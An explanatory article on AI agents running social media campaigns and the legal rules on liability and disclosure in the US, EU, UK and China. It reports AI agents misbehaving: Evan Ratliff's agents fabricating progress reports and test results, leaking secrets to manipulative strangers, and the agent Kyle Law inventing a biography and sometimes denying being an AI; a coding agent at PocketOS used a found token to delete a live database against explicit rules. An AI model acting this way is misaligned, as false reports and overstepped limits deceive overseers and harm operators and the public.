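# Autonomous AI agents running social media campaigns and the norms they should follow

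## What does an AI agent do when it runs a social media campaign?

A social media campaign is a planned series of posts, replies and messages that a company, public body or private person uses to seek attention or try to change opinions on services such as LinkedIn, Instagram or X. In ordinary marketing, people used to write this material and use software for little more than scheduling. Some campaigns now run on AI agents. An AI agent is software built on a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, the journalist Evan Ratliff gives the example of an agent that books a plane ticket once the user supplies the destination, date and credit card number. The same programme cites a McKinsey survey of nearly 2,000 people,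 62 percent of whom said that their companies were at least experimenting with agents. That figure includes companies that were only experimenting and covers every sort of office work, so it doesn't show how many use agents on social media.

The operator is the person or organisation that sets the agent's goal and gives it access to accounts. The model developer, the company that trained the underlying language model, usually has no part in planning the campaign. The agent posts under a persona, which may be a real or invented identity. When a post does harm, lawmakers and courts have to decide which of these parties is legally responsible.

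Most of the argument about such campaigns concerns four practices. Disclosure means telling readers that a machine writes an account's posts or that a business paid for a post, and people dispute whether either should be required. Astroturfing is organised messaging disguised as independent, spontaneous support, and agents can supply the fake supporters cheaply. Provocation here means needling or attacking a named person to draw an audience to the quarrel. Engagement baiting means posting to trigger reactions for their own sake, by asking for them or by stirring up anger or curiosity.

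### The working loop

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer connects it to a program that can take actions, called tools, such as fetching a web page, publishing a post or saving a note. When the model's text calls for one of these actions, the program carries it out and returns the result to the model.

A bakery might use an agent to attract more customers from its own town. The operator writes a prompt, the instructions that the model receives every time it runs: attract local followers, keep the tone friendly, mention the new rye loaf. At intervals, the program fetches recent comments, posts from nearby accounts and the bakery's own figures, and adds them to the model's input. Strangers wrote much of that text, so they have some influence over what the agent does next. Ratliff has run several agents with open email addresses, and in Clearer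 Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026) he reports that they try to help whoever approaches them. He says they will give away company secrets unless the prompt forbids it, and that they fall "every time" for a stranger who pretends to know them already.

The model then drafts a post or a reply. Some operators divide this work between models to save money. Ratliff, for example, has used a cheap model to decide which emails need an answer and a more expensive one to write the answers. To publish, the program either sends the text through an interface the platform provides for other software or uses the website as a person would, by logging in and filling in the text boxes.

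Some hours later, the program collects the post's engagement, which is the number of reactions such as likes, replies, shares, clicks and follows. The model compares these counts with earlier results and writes a conclusion in a memory file, for example that questions about breakfast drew more replies than photographs of bread. The model uses that note when it writes the next draft. This works without retraining the language model, because the adjustment can take place entirely in the text it is given.

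An agent's loop needs a trigger to start. Ratliff's agents sat idle until they received one, such as a calendar alert, an email or a message on the office chat service Slack. They were harder to stop, and he describes agents that began chatting about weekend hikes and kept triggering each other until the account had used up its paid credits. He now writes limits into their prompts, such as letting an agent contribute to a given conversation only once or twice. On a social platform every reply is a possible trigger, so two automated accounts could presumably keep each other going in the same way.

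An agent can carry out a task with many steps from a single instruction. Ratliff asked one agent to find venture capitalists who had invested in AI and send each a tailored email. He says the agent can search the web, build the spreadsheet and send the pitches in about 15 minutes. Some messages bounced because the agent had found the wrong address, and some recipients wrote back to ask where it had got their address and how to have it removed. A social media campaign of unsolicited replies to strangers would use the same steps.

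Ratliff had more trouble finding out what his agents had done. In *Winners Win* (2025), an episode of his podcast Shell Game, he explains that he had one agent send him a report at four every morning on its work from the day before. He slowly noticed that it was copying tasks from earlier days and listing them as yesterday's. Agents also phoned him with the results of user tests that had never taken place. In the Scientific American interview, he guessed that roughly a tenth of what they told him was invented. An operator who asks the agent how a campaign is going without checking the platform's own counts may therefore get a fluent but false answer.

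### Degrees of autonomy

The least autonomous tool is a scheduler, which publishes posts written by a person at the hour that person chose. A writing aid does somewhat more. LinkedIn's "enhance your post" feature, for example, let users edit a post with AI, though Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company would replace it with one that only proofreads. With both schedulers and writing aids, a person still starts each post and decides to publish it, so neither is an agent in the sense used here.

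When human approval is required, the agent reads and drafts, but a person must accept each post or reply before it appears. A looser arrangement lets the agent publish routine posts alone but hold delicate ones for review, such as an answer to an angry customer. In a third, the agent publishes everything and a person reads the posts afterwards. In the loosest arrangement, nobody reviews the account, and the operator may learn what the agent has posted only when someone complains.

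Operators rarely give an agent one fixed degree of autonomy, because they can set it separately for each kind of action and change it from week to week. In a podcast interview transcribed by StationLM, Ratliff says he wavers over how much autonomy to allow. When he leaves his agents alone, one may arrange a meeting by email and hold it, or sign up for a webinar and attend, and he listens to the recording later. An operator who can review an agent's work may also choose not to. Ratliff could have edited the slides his agents made for investors, but he left them unchanged because he wanted the agents to be responsible for them.

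### How agents differ from scripted bots

Automated accounts are much older than language models. A scripted bot follows rules that a programmer wrote in advance, such as replying with a discount code to any post that contains the word "coffee". Anyone who reads the script knows what the bot can publish. Its messages tend to repeat, which helps platforms and users spot them.

An agent writes new text each time and can respond to remarks that no programmer foresaw. It can also choose between actions, so the same goal may lead it to post, reply or wait. As a result, the operator cannot predict its behaviour from the instructions alone. When Ratliff raised awkward subjects by phone, several of his agents ended the call and claimed to have another meeting, although their prompts contained no such instruction. Agents and scripts fail most differently in unusual situations. A script that receives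 a message outside its rules does nothing or sends its stock reply, but a language model will normally produce an answer that sounds reasonable whether or not it is true.

Ratliff cautions against reading too much into such stories. Small changes to the wording of a prompt can substantially alter an agent's behaviour, so people who have not seen the prompt cannot tell how much of that behaviour the operator scripted. This applies to his own agents too, since he told them to play the staff of a start-up.

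The older kind of spam still exists. The link-sharing site Digg shut down its app in March 2026 and laid off staff, and its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, said the company needed time to fight bot spam that had got out of control. According to a company blog post quoted by Fortune, spammers arrived as soon as the test version opened, because links from Digg still had some effect on Google's rankings. Spammers don't need agents to exploit that effect, so a platform that sees a flood of automated posts cannot assume that agents wrote them.

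### The case of Kyle Law

Ratliff's best-known agent, Kyle Law, ran its own LinkedIn account. Kyle was chief executive of HurumoAI, a company Ratliff began building in June 2025 with help from Maty Bohacek, a Stanford undergraduate who does AI research. Apart from Ratliff and, for a time, one human intern, the staff consisted of five AI agents, two of them cofounders. Ratliff wanted to test the technology industry's talk of billion-dollar companies with a single human member, and he told the story in the second season of Shell Game. The agents could use email, Slack, phone and video. They built a working app, Sloth Surf, which watches videos for people who are trying not to procrastinate and sends them a summary.

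Ratliff's original prompt gave the agent little detail, describing a start-up type who was thinking of cofounding a company. When Ratliff phoned and asked the agent about itself, it said it had studied at Stanford and worked at two earlier start-ups, one of them in financial technology. None of this was in the prompt. But the system recorded every interaction in a Google document that served as the agent's memory, and the agent consulted that document in later conversations. Once the invented career was in the file, the agent repeated it when people asked, and each repetition was recorded too. The account's persona thus acquired a false biography that nobody had set out to write. The brash, hard-working founder's manner that listeners associate with Kyle built up in the same way. By early 2026, Ratliff thought the document ran to about 300 pages.

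Ratliff told all his agents to make LinkedIn profiles, and they logged in and filled in their own details. LinkedIn soon shut down every profile except Kyle's, suspecting that they belonged to bots. Ratliff had been thinking of giving the chief executive's job to the other cofounder, an agent named Megan Flores. He dropped the idea when her profile disappeared, because he thought a chief executive who courts investors needs a LinkedIn page.

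The agent posted about its start-up experience in the typical LinkedIn style: a short, punchy opening, a couple of paragraphs of advice and sometimes a question to readers. One post began by claiming that hiring is easy and keeping people is hard, and ended with "What's your hardest hiring experience?" Another began "Hiring is hard." Ratliff noticed the inconsistency but still thought the posts were excellent imitations. The account gathered over 300 connections and, according to the summary of the TechStuff episode *LinkedIn Loved This AI Agent. And Then They Banned It*, got regular engagement. That is a modest audience compared with those of the people the agent was imitating. The agent was also a character in a popular podcast, so it is hard to tell how much of its audience came from the posts alone.

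Ratliff believes that most of Kyle's connections knew it was an AI, "but not all". Kyle's prompt didn't say whether it was an AI, so it generally behaved as a human founder would and agreed that it was an AI if someone said so. It occasionally denied being one, even though its memory file recorded that it was. But when it pitched to investors, it announced the world's first start-up founded and led by AI.

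LinkedIn's marketing department then wrote to Ratliff. They had heard the podcast, wanted to learn what AI agents might do for them, and asked whether Kyle could come too. Ratliff and Kyle gave a remote video talk to what Ratliff says were over 500 LinkedIn employees, and LinkedIn banned Kyle's account the next day.

According to Ratliff, LinkedIn argued that the account amounted to "inauthentic engagement". He acknowledges that the site's terms exclude bots, but he is less persuaded by the word "inauthentic", because he thinks that people on LinkedIn were not being authentic to begin with and that half of them already write their posts with AI. He also grants that someone who cares about the site could reasonably object to being unable to tell which posts come from an agent, and says he feels much the same about journalism.

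404 Media reported that LinkedIn also removed at least two profiles openly created for AI "co-workers". One, under the name Ella, included a promise to outperform any human social media team. Kyle's account lasted longer than those of its fellow agents, and Ratliff guesses that its bland posts about leadership escaped notice. The timing of the ban suggests that LinkedIn acted because its staff had met the agent, rather than because its software had detected it.

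## Who is responsible for what the agent posts?

An AI agent is not a legal person. Nobody can sue it and it has no money to pay damages, so when one of its posts misleads or injures someone, a court or regulator has to look for a person or company behind it. There may be several. Suppose the bakery in the earlier example hires a marketing agency, which rents a ready-made agent from a software firm, the toolmaker. The toolmaker built the agent on a model developer's language model, and the agent posts on Instagram. It then posts that the rye loaf lowers blood pressure, a claim that nobody at any of the five companies wrote or read before it appeared.

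The bakery is the easiest target, because the claim advertises its bread. In *Agentic AI In Advertising*, a guide from the law firm Davis+Gilbert, Kumar (2026) suggests that US regulators may focus on the brand because it is the company that consumers deal with. Kumar also warns that a brand does not pass liability to a supplier by renting its technology. The agency set the agent's goal and holds the passwords, so it is an operator too. The companies can agree by contract who will reimburse whom, but the contract may not protect the bakery from a regulator.

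The toolmaker's share of responsibility depends on what it designed. In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Brinsa (2026) imagines an employee who asks an agent to draft a reply to a complaint. The employer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the toolmaker has set it to send messages without confirmation. If the reply reveals private information, the employee, the employer and the toolmaker have all contributed.

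The platform usually has the strongest protection. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally bars US courts from treating a platform as the publisher of material that someone else supplied. That protection is much less certain when the platform's own AI wrote the text.

European law also assigns duties by role. *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider, which puts a system on the market under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. Deployers must assign competent human overseers to high-risk systems, which do not include ordinary brand marketing. For products sold from December 2026, the revised Product Liability Directive makes software developers liable for defects without proof of fault. But it covers injury, damaged property and lost personal data, not the financial loss that a misleading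 advert more often causes its readers.

### Deception without intent

In the United States, the main law against misleading marketing is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and restated its test for deception in a draft policy on AI in July 2026. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, a company deceives when it makes a claim or omission, or follows a practice, that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and is "material", meaning it could affect what the consumer decides.

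The FTC's test for deception depends on the message and its likely effect on readers, not on what the company knew or intended. If rye bread does not lower blood pressure, the bakery's post is deceptive whether the baker lied, made an honest mistake or never saw the post before it was published. This rule is older than language models, but it matters more when software chooses the words, because if the FTC had to prove intent, an operator could protect itself by reading as little as possible of what its agent published. Kumar therefore expects that a lack of human intent will not protect brands.

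Other laws do depend on what someone knew or intended. A fraud claim generally fails unless the speaker knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. Defamation law, which covers false statements that damage a reputation, has its own fault requirements. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer without permission. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that the law professor Paul Ohm told a 2026 Senate hearing that this intent requirement makes hacking laws poorly equipped to deal with agents. If an agent looking for customers broke into a private database, prosecutors might struggle to show that any human had intended it.

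To collect civil penalties from a company that broke one of its rules, even the FTC must show that the company knew its conduct was forbidden, or that the circumstances imply it knew. An unsupervised post can therefore be deceptive without exposing the operator to every available penalty.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Negligence lies between these positions. The injured person must prove a lack of reasonable care, but not an intent to deceive. An early decision against a company over its chatbot's statements was based on negligence.

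In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already flown could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two tickets for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars, applied in time but got no refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers, who decided the case for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also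 saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

People often cite the case for more than it decided. The tribunal handles small claims, and its rulings do not bind courts. Air Canada never explained its argument about the chatbot, so Rivers did not have to answer a well-developed version of it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) sees the ruling as a modest step from earlier law, since courts had already dealt with companies' liability for pre-programmed automated tools. Rivers also based the airline's duty of care on its commercial relationship with Moffatt, and a brand may have no such relationship with someone who merely reads its post on Instagram.

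In a later US case, Mobley v. Workday (2024), a federal judge in California let a job applicant sue a maker of hiring software on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of a representative. The judge was applying employment discrimination law and decided only that the claim could go ahead.

### Making a tool and using it: the Rytr case

The FTC has changed its position on how responsible a toolmaker is for its customers' deception. Rytr, a small US company, sold a package of more than 40 AI writing tools, including one that wrote customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr of giving its customers the means to deceive and of engaging in an unfair practice. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*, the agency alleged that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews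 and that the tool's "likely only use" was to produce fake ones.

MediaPost's *AI Company Rytr Enabled Users To Create Fake Reviews, FTC Charges* reports that Rytr settled without admitting or denying the charges. That December the FTC voted three to two to approve a final order barring Rytr from selling any service for writing reviews or testimonials.

Andrew Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), he objected that the FTC was condemning a tool because someone might misuse it. He argued that, by the same reasoning, makers of pencils, printers and billboards would also be breaking the law. Holyoak, the other dissenter, pointed out that Rytr's users could read the drafts, change them and copy them out by hand.

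Ferguson later became chairman, and in July 2025 the White House told the FTC to review past orders that might hold back AI. The agency set the Rytr order aside on 22 December 2025, a date given in Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025). The legal reasons appear in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*. A supplier can break Section 5 by handing others the means to mislead the public, and the agency described three situations in which this theory may apply:

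- **Deceptive material.** The supplier gives sellers misleading marketing material, which they use on consumers. A marketing agency that delivered false posts to a brand could fall under this heading.
- **An inherently deceptive product.** Rytr's tool was not one, the FTC reasoned, because a customer could use it to write the first draft of an honest review.
- **Knowledge.** The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use the product to break the law.

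Rytr's records showed that some users had generated reviews in bulk. But the FTC had never alleged that the company knew, or should have known, that people were using the reviews to deceive, or even that anyone had published them. The agency also found that its own complaint did not adequately support the substantial injury required for an unfairness charge.

The FTC's current view is thus that making a tool that can deceive is not in itself an offence, though using one to deceive still is. The law firm Fox Rothschild, in *FTC dismissal of settlement with AI company signals shift in enforcement focus* (2026), notes that the agency also wrote to companies reminding them of its 2024 rule against fake reviews, and sees its attention shifting from technology to conduct. In the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the FTC's Corporate Pardon of Rytr*, Ben Winters complained that the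 agency had put technology companies' profits over people. Critics have a practical point, since stopping one supplier is easier than tracing thousands of anonymous reviewers.

The decision may protect the makers of social media agents less than it protected Rytr, which only drafted text. An agent service often also publishes the text and stores the results, so its maker may have the evidence of publication that the complaint lacked. A company that markets its agents as a source of fake satisfied customers would have trouble comparing itself to a pencil factory. The comparison better suits the developer of a general-purpose model, which may never see the social media account. But developers are still responsible for their own claims. Brinsa points out that on the day Ferguson dissented over Rytr, he supported a case against DoNotPay, which the FTC accused of misleading consumers about what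 its AI could do.

No court ruled on this. The FTC had only two commissioners, Ferguson and Mark Meador, when it set the order aside, and a later Commission could read Section 5 more broadly.

### Ferguson on agents as tools

On 25 September 2026, two years after his dissent, Ferguson was asked about hacking at a Reuters conference in Austin, Texas. OpenAI had told Australia that one of its agents had broken into a government health portal. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (Bolt, 2026), published by the conservative site Townhall, quotes his answer at length. Ferguson promised to keep resisting the idea that agents have wills of their own and "break loose". He said AI companies had announced that systems had escaped their control, but that audit trails, the records of what a system was told and did, later showed the systems following instructions. He compared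 an agent to a hammer: "The man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct."

Ferguson's speech created no rule, and it doesn't bind operators, courts, or the FTC, which acts through votes of its commissioners. FTC officials often say that their remarks don't commit the agency. Mufarrige (2026), who runs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, noted in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* that the views were his own and not necessarily the Commission's. Section 5 does bind operators, and it applied to their agents' posts before Ferguson spoke.

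The remarks are still good evidence of how the chairman wants to use the powers he has. *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that he had told lawmakers in April that the agency would apply its existing authority to deceptive AI claims and AI-assisted fraud, but should not oversee the technology as a whole. Five days after the Austin event, a senior official confirmed an industry-wide investigation of AI developers (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026).

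Some readers took the speech as a warning to model developers in particular. In the Australian case, the developer was answering for its own agent, which it had both built and used. In a brand's social media campaign, the operator is normally the one using the agent.

### "The agent did it on its own"

Ferguson's account of the audit trails is too simple to cover every case. Brinsa describes an incident from April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. A coding agent ran into a login problem, found a password-like token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database, all in about nine seconds. The agent broke explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given it, but people had left a powerful token within its reach, and the cloud service did not require a second confirmation. In a milder example, the agent Kyle Law invented a Stanford degree for itself,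 but Ratliff had set up the memory file that preserved the claim.

An operator who says that nobody asked for a particular post may be telling the truth, but how much that helps depends on the law. It is nearly irrelevant to a charge of deception under Section 5. In a negligence case it could even hurt the operator, because language models are known to make things up, and letting one publish unreviewed claims about health or prices looks careless. The defence is strongest where the law requires intent, but even there it weakens once the operator has read complaints about a false claim and left the agent running, because the operator can no longer claim not to have expected the next one.

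Responsibility is harder to assign when a stranger manipulates the agent, as people did with Ratliff's, and gets it to publish something false. The operator is partly a victim, but it chose to let strangers' messages influence an account that could post without review. The law on how to divide the blame is unsettled. If the agent crossed a limit its maker had promised it would respect, Hennis thinks the design may be at fault. That might help the operator recover money from the maker, but readers would still have seen a false post on the brand's account.

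### Records of who authorised what

Zweifel-Keegan argues that Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails creates a "de facto federal standard", and predicts that companies will need tamper-proof logs of every instruction. No FTC rule requires a company that runs a social media agent to keep such logs, but ordinary litigation already gives operators a reason to do so. Air Canada lost a defence based on its contract terms because it did not produce them. It also offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers inferred that such evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure.

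Kumar, Hennis and Zweifel-Keegan all stress records of authority as well as output. For a social media agent, a usable file would contain:

- the goal and prompt in force when the post went out, with the author and date of each change;
- the accounts, tools and passwords open to the agent, and the name of whoever granted them;
- the rules on which posts needed human approval, and who approved each one that did;
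- the model version, the messages and pages the agent had just read, and its memory file at that moment;
- every action the agent took, with the exact text and time of each post, edit and deletion;
- complaints and warnings, who received them and what they did next;
- the contracts between the brand, its agency and the toolmaker.

The program around the model has to record these things as they happen, because the agent's own explanation is a poor substitute. The PocketOS agent wrote a confession listing the principles it had violated, but a language model can write a convincing confession as easily as it can write false progress reports like those Ratliff received. Good logs also create a risk for the operator, because they can prove what the company knew. They might show, for example, that three customers complained about the blood-pressure claim and that a manager opened each message.

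## Must an account say that it is run by a machine?

In the European Union, an account that uses an AI agent to talk to people generally has to disclose this. In the United States, the requirement depends on the state, the account's purpose and sometimes its operator's intent. The laws are hard to compare because people use "AI disclosure" to mean disclosing that software runs an account, that a picture or video is synthetic, or who operates the account.

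If the bakery's agent posts a photograph that the baker took, the account is automated but the image is genuine. If the baker writes every post herself and illustrates them with generated pictures of bread, the images are synthetic but the account isn't automated. A reader who knows whether the account is automated and whether its images are synthetic still can't tell whether the page belongs to the bakery, its marketing agency or a competitor. Advertising law separately requires disclosure when a business has paid for a post.

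### California's bot law

California's bot disclosure law, SB 1001, took effect in July 2019. According to Akin Gump's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019), it defines a bot as an automated online account on which "all or substantially all of the actions or posts" are "not the result of a person". The law exempts companies that run online platforms.

Unlabelled bots remain legal for many purposes. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, an operator breaks the law only if all of these conditions hold:

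- the operator uses the bot to communicate or interact online with a person in California;
- the operator intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity;
- the purpose of misleading them is to deceive them knowingly about the content of the message;
- the aim is to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

An operator is not liable if it discloses the bot clearly, conspicuously and in a way reasonably designed to inform the people the bot deals with.

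Because of the condition about content, the law does not cover a good deal of ordinary marketing. If the agent posts as Rosa, an invented baker, and correctly announces that the rye loaf costs six dollars, it misleads readers about Rosa but not about the loaf. If the post adds that Rosa eats the loaf every morning, the message itself contains a falsehood, and the case against the bakery becomes stronger. The case would be weak if the agent made up a claim that rye lowers blood pressure and nobody at the bakery saw it, because the law requires knowing deception. The Federal Trade Commission could pursue that claim more easily because it need not prove intent.

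A bill to tighten the law failed in 2025. It would have required bots to identify themselves before interacting with anyone, answer truthfully when asked what they were and never pass themselves off as human, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025). The Assembly passed the bill, but a Senate committee held it back on 29 August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). A 2026 copy of the California Legislature's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 17941* (2018) still lists only the original act in its history.

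California has since regulated one kind of bot more strictly. A law enacted on 28 September 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1609*, 2026) bars businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue from presenting a customer service chatbot as human. They must also disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would probably be misled. Neither rule requires proof of intent. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. An agent that answers buyers' questions under a supermarket chain's Instagram posts seems to fit the law's definition of a customer service chatbot, but one that only publishes adverts does not. The bakery is far too small for the law to apply.

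### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act does not depend on an intent to deceive. It divides its duties between an AI system's provider and the deployer that uses it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain four duties that matter for social media:

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from | Main exceptions |
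|---|---|---|---|
| Inform people that they are interacting with an AI system | Provider | 2 August 2026 | The interaction is obviously with AI; lawful use against crime |
| Put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, audio and video | Provider | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems on the market before 2 August | Standard editing help; edits that leave the user's material substantially unchanged; lawful use against crime |
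| Label deep fakes visibly or audibly | Deployer | 2 August 2026 | Lawful use against crime; lighter labelling for evident art, satire or fiction |
| Label AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | 2 August 2026 | Human review combined with editorial responsibility; lawful use against crime |

The later date for machine-readable marks comes from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amended the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and also postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. Article 50's duty to inform people still applied from August to any agent that replies to them, however old its software was, though some commentary wrongly treats the whole Act as delayed.

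The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the Commission approved their content in July but put off formal adoption until the translations were ready. By November, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) page described them as adopted and offered them in more than twenty languages.

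The Commission lists AI bots on social networks among the systems that must disclose that they are AI when they interact with people. The duty covers only exchanges that can run both ways, but a person need not start them, so an unsolicited reply to a stranger counts. An agent that publishes posts and cannot respond to anyone probably falls outside the duty. If the bakery lets the same agent answer comments, the duty applies.

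The European Commission would limit the exception for obvious cases to situations where an average member of the likely audience has almost no doubt that they are dealing with a machine. It rules the exception out where the public includes children or others who are easily confused, which is true of most social platforms. A notice in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is an invisible watermark or a vague word such as "assistant". One prominent notice before a person's first exchange with the system usually suffices. But people often see a reply in their feed without opening the account's profile, so the biography may be a poor place for the notice.

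An agent must also say that it is an AI if someone asks. Kyle Law, the LinkedIn agent that occasionally denied being an AI, would break this rule.

The Commission wants agents, unlike simple chatbots, to disclose both that they are artificial and the person on whose behalf they act. Its reasons are that agents act with delegated authority and that someone needs to answer for what they do. The second disclosure is open to challenge, because Article 50 itself only requires that people learn they are interacting with an AI system.

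The company that makes and sells the bakery's agent is usually the provider, so it must build in these disclosures. A company that develops an agent for its own use is both provider and deployer. A brand that commissions an advert from an agency and takes no part in deciding how the agency uses AI is not a deployer.

**Synthetic content.** The machine-readable mark is meant for detection software, so a reader scrolling past will not notice it. The duty covers text as well as pictures, but not short items such as single words, image captions and alt-text (the written descriptions of images that screen readers speak aloud). It also does not cover an agent's actions that contain no generated content, so under the guidelines a bare like needs no mark. GovAI's *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50 of the EU AI Act* had warned that people could mistake synthetic likes and shares for genuine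 human opinion. It is less clear whether a like could count as an interaction, which the Commission defines as an exchange of "information or actions".

Deep fakes need a label that people can perceive without special tools. The Commission's examples of deep fakes include an AI-generated product picture that makes the goods look better than they are. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) notes that realistic AI personas also count, because the person need only be someone who could plausibly have existed. So an AI-made influencer who tries out a sponsored product needs the full label, not the lighter one for art.

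Under the public-interest rule, ordinary advertising text needs no visible label, but the Commission does not extend this exemption to claims about health, consumer safety or sustainability. An agent can post "Our rye is back on Saturday" without a label, but a post about blood pressure probably needs one unless somebody has reviewed it properly.

The fine for breaching Article 50 can be up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is the lower of the two. If the bakery had an annual turnover of €2 million, its maximum fine would be €60,000.

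### New York's synthetic performers

New York's law concerns what appears in an advert, regardless of who or what runs the account. *An act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2025), the text of the law, defines a synthetic performer as a digital creation intended to look like a human performer in a visual or audiovisual performance, but not recognisable as any identifiable real one. A business that produces or creates an advert containing a synthetic performer must disclose this conspicuously if it has "actual knowledge" of it. Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026) reports that the governor signed the law on 11 December 2025, and it took effect on 9 June 2026. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

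New York's law exempts audio adverts, adverts that use AI only to translate a human performer's words, and adverts for films, games and similar works if the synthetic performer's use in the advert is consistent with its use in the work. Companies that carry an advert are not liable for it. McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law* notes that the law does not expressly let private people sue, which probably leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general or another state authority.

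The duty to disclose applies even if the advert is not misleading. Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) stresses that the mere presence of a synthetic performer triggers it. A video advert in which a synthetic customer eats real bread and says only true things about it would need a disclosure. A text account that posts thousands of times under an invented name would not, because a name and a writing style are not a visual performance. A generated face in a profile picture is harder to classify.

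The knowledge requirement is a poor fit for autonomous agents. If the bakery's agent makes a video with an image generator and publishes it overnight, the owner may truthfully say she didn't know it contained a synthetic customer. Her defence would be weaker if she had told the agent to "make clips with happy customers" or had read a complaint about the video, but the law still gives operators some reason not to look at what their agents produce.

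### The United Kingdom and China

The United Kingdom has no general law like Article 50 or California's bot law. But British consumer law prohibits misleading commercial practices, including traders posing as ordinary consumers, so an operator can still break the law by running an undisclosed agent. Because the duty comes from the deception, an honest brand account need not say that it is automated.

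Britain's Elections Act 2022 requires certain digital political campaign material to carry an "imprint" with the name and address of its promoter and of anyone on whose behalf the promoter publishes it. A party whose AI agent posts such material needs the imprint just as it would if a volunteer had written it. Voters can learn from the imprint who is behind the message, but not whether a machine wrote it.

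China has gone furthest in labelling content. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other bodies issued labelling measures that took effect on 1 September 2025. AI services must put hidden labels in file metadata, and visible labels on the kinds of output that could confuse the public. Platforms check uploads for hidden labels and other traces of AI generation, and if they find any, they mark the content as AI-generated or suspected of being so. Users who publish AI-generated material must declare it with the platform's tool. The measures also forbid maliciously removing or forging labels.

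These labels attach to each item, so a Chinese brand account could label every post without ever stating that an agent chooses what to publish. Chinese law separately requires users of publishing services to register with their real identity, so the platform, and through it the state, can find out who is behind an account even when readers cannot.

### When a person approves the posts in bulk

The bakery might try to avoid the question by having a person approve what the agent writes. Every Monday the agent presents sixty draft posts and replies. The owner scrolls through them in two minutes and presses "approve all".

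California's definition does not mention approval, and it can plausibly be read in two ways. On the first reading, each of the sixty items is "the result of a person" because none would have appeared without the owner's click. On the second, they are not, because the click did not affect the wording, the timing or the choice of whom to answer. If a single click were always enough, any operator could avoid the law with a trivial change to the software. The first reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words and the second to the purpose of the law, so a careful operator would not rely on either.

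The definition also covers "actions", which the owner may not review when approving items in bulk. If the owner approves sixty items in a week while the agent likes, follows and reposts 3,000 times on its own, 98 percent of the account's activity has no human involvement. Even then, the account would break the law only if the operator meant to deceive buyers or voters.

The EU position is firmer. For replies, the European Commission warns against using the mere possibility of human review to avoid the duty to inform. Disclosure is unnecessary only if people have "properly reviewed and sent" the messages and are the main partners in the conversation. Spending two seconds on each message is unlikely to meet that standard. But the Commission treats the agent as assistance to a human speaker when a member of staff reads a customer's question, corrects the agent's draft and sends it.

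For public-interest text, the reviewer must examine the substance and at least check the facts. The reviewer needs relevant knowledge, and somebody must hold editorial responsibility and make their identity and contact details public. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* adds that spell-checking does not count. Approving the blood-pressure claim along with the other fifty-nine items would therefore not qualify for the exception. The exception also lapses if the agent substantively rewrites a text after sign-off.

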